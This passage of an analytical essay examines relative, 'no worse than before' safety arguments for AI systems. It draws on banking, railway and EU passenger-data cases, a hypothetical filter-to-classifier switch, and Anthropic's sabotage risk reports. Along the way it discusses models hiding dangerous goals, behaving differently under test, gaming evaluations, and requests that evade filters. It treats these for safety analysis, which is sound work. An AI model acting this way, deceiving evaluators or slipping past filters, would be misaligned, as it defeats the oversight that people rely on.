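Under the directive, a police unit could not use a self-updating model even if it found twice as many traffickers as the written criteria and produced half as many wrong matches. The lower error rate would count in its favour on proportionality, because the Court wants criteria that wrongly identify as few innocent people as possible. But a passenger who suspects discrimination has to challenge a single match, and an average over millions of passengers does little to explain why that match occurred. Where the law gives people a right to challenge a result, reviewability is therefore a separate requirement from performance, and a claim that the model misses no more cases than the rules it replaces cannot satisfy it.

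One reply is that the alternative may be no easier to review. Gerards doubts that profiling by humans would be more transparent or make fewer errors, and points out that people also think in stereotypes. Written rules can be obscure in practice too. At U.S. Bank, nobody could have told from a customer's file whether the cap on alerts had kept analysts from seeing that customer's transactions.

An older case that Biltgen describes shows that a system can be opaque without any machine learning. Spain had refused entry or visas to two Algerian men, both married to Spanish citizens, because Germany had entered alerts about them in a shared European database. The database did not include reasons for the alerts. In 2006 the Court held that Spain should have checked whether the men posed a genuine threat, and that Germany should have made further information available.

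The reply is a good argument for examining rules as closely as models, but secrecy is still different from opacity. Germany could tell Spain why it had entered the alerts, and a bank can show a judge its written rules. A developer can disclose every weight in a model and still be unable to give an understandable reason for one match.

Officials could test how large that difference is in practice by reviewing 100 matches, once with written criteria and once with a model's explanations. Twenty of the matches would come from a deliberately faulty criterion. Thönnes and Vavoula warn that reviewers tend to trust automated results, especially those that fit their own prejudices, so the officials might miss many of the faulty matches either way. If they caught just as many with the model's explanations as with written criteria, the Court's argument about opacity would be much weaker for that model,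 though the directive would still require pre-determined criteria.

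## Equivalence arguments in AI safety cases

A claim of equal performance can leave out other requirements, such as reviewability, which mattered in the passenger-data judgment. Safety cases help expose such gaps because the developer has to write down everything that must be true for the conclusion to follow.

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides a safety case into claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "this model cannot write working malware". Evidence is test results, records and other established facts. The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. For example, a model's failure on all 50 malware tasks in a test supports the claim only if the tasks resembled writing real malware and the model performed as well as it could.

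An absolute argument is that the new system's risk is below a fixed limit, and a relative argument is that it is no higher than the old system's. Neither implies the other. Suppose the limit is a 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious accident per year. If the old system's risk was 1 in 1,000, a new system at 1 in 2,000 has half the risk but is still five times over the limit. If the old system's risk was 1 in a million, the new one could be ten times riskier and still be well within the limit.

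### The railway principle

Railway engineers call the relative argument GAMAB, from the French for "globally at least as good". *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) describes a close variant called GAME ("globally at least equivalent"), which France used before the EU adopted a common method for assessing railway safety. A French decree of March 2012 applies the idea to the national rail network, which must be at least as safe overall after any change in technology, equipment or organisation as it was before.

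The word "overall" allows one risk to rise if another falls by more. Suppose a new control system reduces expected collisions from 10 a decade to 4 but raises accidents at platform doors from 1 to 3. The total falls from 11 to 7, so the system passes. But the white paper also describes a stricter version of GAME, under which differences from the old system must neither introduce new risks nor increase existing ones. The system fails this version because accidents at platform doors increase. Banks must likewise choose between comparing total missed cases and checking whether the new system catches everything the old one caught.

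According to the white paper, a new railway system can be compared with an old one only if the old one has the same functions and operates in a similar environment. An independent assessor must also examine the safety case before anyone can apply for approval. *Contribution of Case Based Reasoning (CBR)* (2012), a paper on learning from railway accidents, adds that the existing system must be one "that is known safe", so the argument also requires judging whether the old system is safe in itself.

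### How AI safety cases came to use comparisons

Research on safety cases for AI grew quickly from 2024. Lee and colleagues describe two early proposals, both built on absolute arguments. Goemans and colleagues wrote a template for arguing that a model is unable to carry out dangerous cyberattacks. Buhl and colleagues described both inability arguments and arguments from direct estimates of risk. Comparisons are an attractive alternative because an inability argument fails once a model gains the ability, and direct estimates are hard to make for events that have never happened.

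Lee and colleagues reviewed 112 studies and found that comparative claims often name a baseline without establishing whether anyone had shown it to be safe, or how much worse the new system is allowed to be. Their template requires the developer to justify the baseline and set a non-inferiority margin.

The paper tries the template on a government process for scoring bids from suppliers, in which an AI model replaces one of two human reviewers. On 200 synthetic bids, the human pairs were inconsistent 3.0% of the time and the pairs with an AI reviewer 2.8%. The paper concludes that the new process is no worse. The difference is less than half a bid in 200, and the acceptance limit of 5% would have allowed a process noticeably less consistent than the human one. Agreement is also a weak measure of correctness, since two reviewers who make the same mistake will agree on the wrong score.

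### Small marginal risk over existing tools

Some developers assess a new model by its marginal risk, which is the risk it adds beyond that of the tools people already have. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) applies this idea to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Releasing such a model adds very little risk if it only repeats what is already cheap and easy to get elsewhere. The framework would therefore allow simplified evaluation for models well below the best closed ones. It also acknowledges that most evaluations still don't compare models systematically with existing tools, so many claims of small marginal risk lack the comparison they depend on.

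The baseline also changes. Microsoft's safety framework considers how much a model adds to currently available tools, including open-weight models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of developers' policies, objects that this makes Microsoft's assessment depend on other companies' tolerance for risk.

Suppose novices complete a dangerous laboratory procedure in 10 of 100 attempts with only a search engine, and in 20 with the best available model. A new model raises this to 22. Its developer can truthfully report an increase of 2 over existing tools, though the increase over the search engine is 12. If four more developers each add 2 in turn, the figure reaches 30, though each has reported only a small marginal risk. Successive non-inferiority trials can drift in the same way.

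The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI also gives relative claims some weight. Developers who sign it must have outside experts evaluate their models. They are exempt if they have shown that the model is comparably safe to another, or if they cannot find an evaluator after reasonable efforts, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025). The other model must already have been shown to comply with the code, according to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, an encyclopedia article. This condition is sensible, and U.S. Bank's old settings would not have met a similar one. But a developer that wrongly judges two models to be similar also misses the outside evaluation that might have revealed the mistake.

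### Arguments from similarity to an earlier model

The AI developer Anthropic has published several reports that argue partly from experience with its earlier Claude models. Its February 2026 *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 covers the risk that a model might tamper with an organisation's systems or decisions in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic concludes that this risk is "very low but not negligible", which is an absolute claim.

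To support this claim, Anthropic argues that Opus 4.6 does not consistently pursue dangerous goals that its developers never intended. It gives three reasons: its training methods are unlikely to produce such a model, it found no sign of such goals in its tests, and the model is very unlikely to be able to hide them from those tests. Anthropic considers none of these reasons sufficient alone.

The argument from similarity starts with earlier models, including Opus 4.5, which had been in wide use, some of it high-stakes. If any had consistently pursued dangerous goals, Anthropic would probably have seen warning signs, and it saw no significant ones. Opus 4.6 is similar to Opus 4.5 in training and capabilities, so its goals are unlikely to differ dramatically, and tests would probably have caught a smaller change.

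Anthropic calls this "not a fully general form of argument", because it needs a predecessor that was trained in a similar way, was not dramatically less capable, and showed no serious warning signs under close observation. Someone could also have poisoned the new model's training data. A model with dangerous goals might also behave well for months to avoid getting caught, in which case a clean record would prove little. Anthropic finds this very unlikely at current capabilities without earlier failures that would have served as a warning.

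A clean record at Anthropic is stronger evidence of safety than one at a bank that reviews only its alerts, because researchers inside and outside the company had looked for bad behaviour. The strength of that evidence still depends on how likely they were to find any bad behaviour that existed.

In an earlier pilot report on Claude Opus 4, Anthropic (2025) argued that the risk of sabotage was very low and used similarity to extend that conclusion to future models within a stated scope. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, agreed with the conclusion in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) and accepted that the slightly newer Opus 4.1 falls within the scope.

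But the public could not fully check how similar the models were, because Anthropic had redacted some of its evidence that Opus 4 and the earlier Claude Sonnet 3.7 were not far apart in what they could do, along with details of how Opus 4 differed from Opus 4.1. METR thought it reasonable to withhold these details for commercial reasons, but they were the only redactions that mattered to its assessment. METR also found it unclear how much the case for the model's limited reliability depended on continuity with earlier models and how much on test results.

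Similarity arguments do not cover a large jump in ability. In its 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, a considerably more capable model, Anthropic called the overall risk "very low, but higher than for previous models". Anthropic could still describe the risk as very low, but a claim that the new model was at least as safe as the old one would have been false. By August, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic had raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents.

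The choice of predecessor can decide the result of an equivalence comparison. In the system card for Mythos 5, a document on the model's tests, Anthropic describes the model's resistance to malicious attacks as broadly comparable to that of Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview. On coding and computer-use safety tests, Mythos 5 scored between the two. A developer free to pick the baseline after seeing these scores could have claimed an improvement by choosing the weaker predecessor.

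### A keyword filter and its replacement

A narrower change is easier to test. A hypothetical developer runs a chat model behind a filter that blocks any request containing a listed word, such as the name of a toxin or nerve agent. The filter blocks a nurse's question about a medical use of botulinum toxin but lets through a request that describes the toxin without naming it. The developer wants to replace the filter with a learned classifier, which reads the whole request and scores how dangerous it is. For a month, the developer runs both on the same 10 million requests, and staff review every request that either one flags.

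| | Keyword filter | Learned classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Requests flagged | 20,000 | 5,000 |
| Dangerous requests caught | 300 | 420 |
| Dangerous requests only this system caught | 15 | 135 |

The developer claims that the chat model is at least as safe with the classifier as with the keyword filter. The figures look good, but if the developer wants to conclude that the new arrangement is safe enough to use, it also has to defend these sub-claims:

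- The keyword filter was acceptable.
- The tests cover the requests people actually make.
- The classifier's losses stay within a margin fixed in advance.
- The classifier does not lose any severe class of request.
- The checks that follow a blocked request still work.
- The developer monitors the classifier after the switch.

If people made 3,000 dangerous requests that month, the filter caught 10% of them and the classifier caught 14%. The classifier is better, but it may still be far from good enough. U.S. Bank's 2013 thresholds also matched their baseline, but that baseline was unlawful. The developer could judge the baseline separately by asking specialists who have not seen the word list to write dangerous requests, then counting how many the filter blocks.

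The parallel run matters because a test on old records would be one-sided, as in the DNB study. If the developer tested the classifier only on requests that the filter had blocked, every dangerous request would contain a listed word. The developer would not learn whether the classifier catches requests in code or spread over 20 messages. But the people recorded in the parallel run have adapted to the keyword filter, and they will change their wording again once the classifier replaces it.

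Suppose the developer decided beforehand that the classifier could miss at most 10% of the dangerous requests the filter caught. It missed 15 of 300, or 5%, with a 95% interval of roughly 3 to 8%, so it passes. The share of flagged requests that turn out to be dangerous, which resembles the conversion rate that Hong Kong's banking supervisor praised, would be a worse measure. That share is 1.5% for the filter and 8.4% for the classifier, but a classifier that flagged only the most obvious requests could score higher still while missing the rest.

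A total can also hide which kinds of request the classifier loses. Suppose the filter had caught 12 requests about one nerve agent, and 11 of the 15 lost requests are among them. The classifier is still within its margin, but it catches only one of those 12. *Safety Analysis of Autonomous Railway Systems* (Hunter, McDermid and Burton, 2024) warns that average performance can hide rare situations where a system consistently does badly. The same objection applies to HSBC's argument from known types of laundering to unrecorded ones.

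Even if the classifier had caught all 12 requests, it could still miss up to 22% of such requests, at the usual 95% confidence level. Specialists could write 300 more, and if the classifier caught every one, that upper limit would fall to about 1%, though only for requests like those they thought of. The developer could also keep the few keywords for the worst weapons and retire the rest. This would annoy some nurses and chemists, but far fewer than the whole list does.

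Other safeguards may also depend on the filter. Suppose staff review any account with three blocked requests in a week. The classifier flags a quarter as many requests, so someone who collects dangerous instructions piece by piece may never trigger a review. Reviewers who used to see the forbidden word may now see only a score of 0.93, and the EU court raised concerns about such unexplained results in the passenger-data case. Separate evidence is therefore needed that follow-up works. At bunq, the Dutch central bank proved failures of follow-up but not of monitoring. Reading individual files can reveal poor follow-up that is not visible in totals.

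U.S. Bank stopped its tests deliberately, but developers can also fail to notice a problem with a safeguard. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier and retroactively worsened one of its ratings for chemical and biological risk. The hypothetical developer could send a fixed set of dangerous test requests through its classifier every day, which would reveal a complete outage almost at once and a gradual decline more slowly.

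Few published safety cases plan for monitoring a system in operation. Lee and colleagues found that at most a tenth of the studies they reviewed linked safety claims to such monitoring. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) calls for safety cases that cover a system's whole life, not just the decision to deploy it.

### How far banking is a guide

AI filters are closely analogous to transaction monitoring in banks. Both face opponents who adapt, and most of their misses go unnoticed. Parallel runs, planted cases and random samples therefore work in much the same way for both.

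The analogy is weaker for a rare catastrophe. A bank with hundreds of missed cases a month can estimate whether the number is falling, but a developer worried about one disastrous event has none to count. If an earlier model ran for 24 months without a catastrophe, the 95% upper bound on the monthly chance of one is still about 12%. A new model with an equally clean record would hardly narrow this. Anthropic's argument avoids the problem by relying on warning signs, which should be far more common than catastrophes, but it assumes that the warning signs come first.

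Gains and losses are also harder to trade against each other in AI safety cases. A bank might reasonably miss 10 minor tax frauds that its old rules caught in order to catch 15 others, but no number of blocked scam emails makes up for an AI model helping someone release a pathogen.

The bank also has more time to catch what it missed. A launderer whom the system misses in March often keeps using the account and may trigger an alert in April, and an analyst reads the file before the bank decides what to do. A chat model answers within seconds, and nobody can take back a dangerous answer. Later human review can stop the user from asking more, but it may come too late to prevent the harm.

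The railway condition that the old system must have the same functions is hard to meet for the most capable AI models. A new bank model and the rules it replaces both search for suspicious payments. But if an AI model can do something that no earlier model could, the earlier models' safe records are little evidence that the new ability is safe. *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary by thezvi, quotes Anthropic's assurance that a later internal model showed no jump in capability as large as the one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview. This is a reason to rely on experience with Mythos-class models, though the jump could still be substantial.

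Finally, a bank's scoring model gives a transaction the same score in a test as in live use. Advanced AI models, however, increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, according to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. This can bias a comparison in favour of the newer model. Suppose an old model misbehaves in 2% of cases in tests and in real use, while a new one that is better at recognising tests misbehaves in 1% of test cases and 3% of real ones. The tests would show misbehaviour falling by half, although it rose by half in real use. The classifier in the filter example is more like a bank's model, so this objection applies mostly to claims about the goals and behaviour of general-purpose models.

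### Who can check the comparison

Bank supervisors can demand files and penalize a bank that withholds them, while AI evaluators mostly see what developers agree to show them. Ruberry (2026) reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that in September 2026 Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute for testing.

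Five weeks later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team was receiving access similar to an employee's. The six researchers have company laptops, office space and internal tools, according to a Ukrainian news report, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026). Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes but can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance. Anthropic compared the arrangement to regulators placing examiners inside the largest banks.

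The comparison is fair as far as access goes. U.S. Bank's examiners took years to learn how the bank set its alert caps, and evaluators who can talk to staff every day might notice such practices sooner. They can also compare a developer's public claims with its private ones. In August Anthropic told the public that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), in the private version of the report Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and called a higher figure plausible.

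A bank examiner can start a process that ends in a fine, while METR can only publish. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argued in September that Anthropic can withdraw any power METR has over it, and that METR's staff have close social ties to AI developers. Another difficulty arises when the developer pays the evaluator. Anthropic has also hired the consultancy Accenture to evaluate it, and Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what such evaluators should see or how they should report.

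### Why use relative arguments at all

One defence of equivalence arguments is that absolute risk is often impossible to measure. Nobody knows how many dangerous requests the invented developer's chat model receives, so the share that the classifier blocks can't be calculated. But the parallel run shows that the classifier catches 120 more a month than the keyword filter. As Lee and colleagues point out, many AI systems replace human or automated processes that nobody certified as safe, and a comparison may be the best evidence available.

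Refusing a better system also reduces safety. If a supervisor made the developer prove the classifier safe in absolute terms before replacing the keyword filter, about 120 more dangerous requests would get through each month. The supervisor could prevent most of that increase by allowing the switch on relative evidence, keeping the keywords for the worst weapons in place, and setting a deadline for evidence that the whole arrangement is safe enough.

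This defence is strongest when the old system will stay in use if the new one is rejected. The chat model will have some filter either way, so the only choice is which one. A developer that wants to release a more capable chat model can instead keep offering the current one. Delay may deprive users of some benefits, and it reduces safety if the new model is safer. But if the new model is only "about as safe" in tests and can do more damage when it fails, rejecting it makes nobody less safe. To justify the release, the developer would need an absolute argument about the new abilities, because the old model provides no baseline for them.
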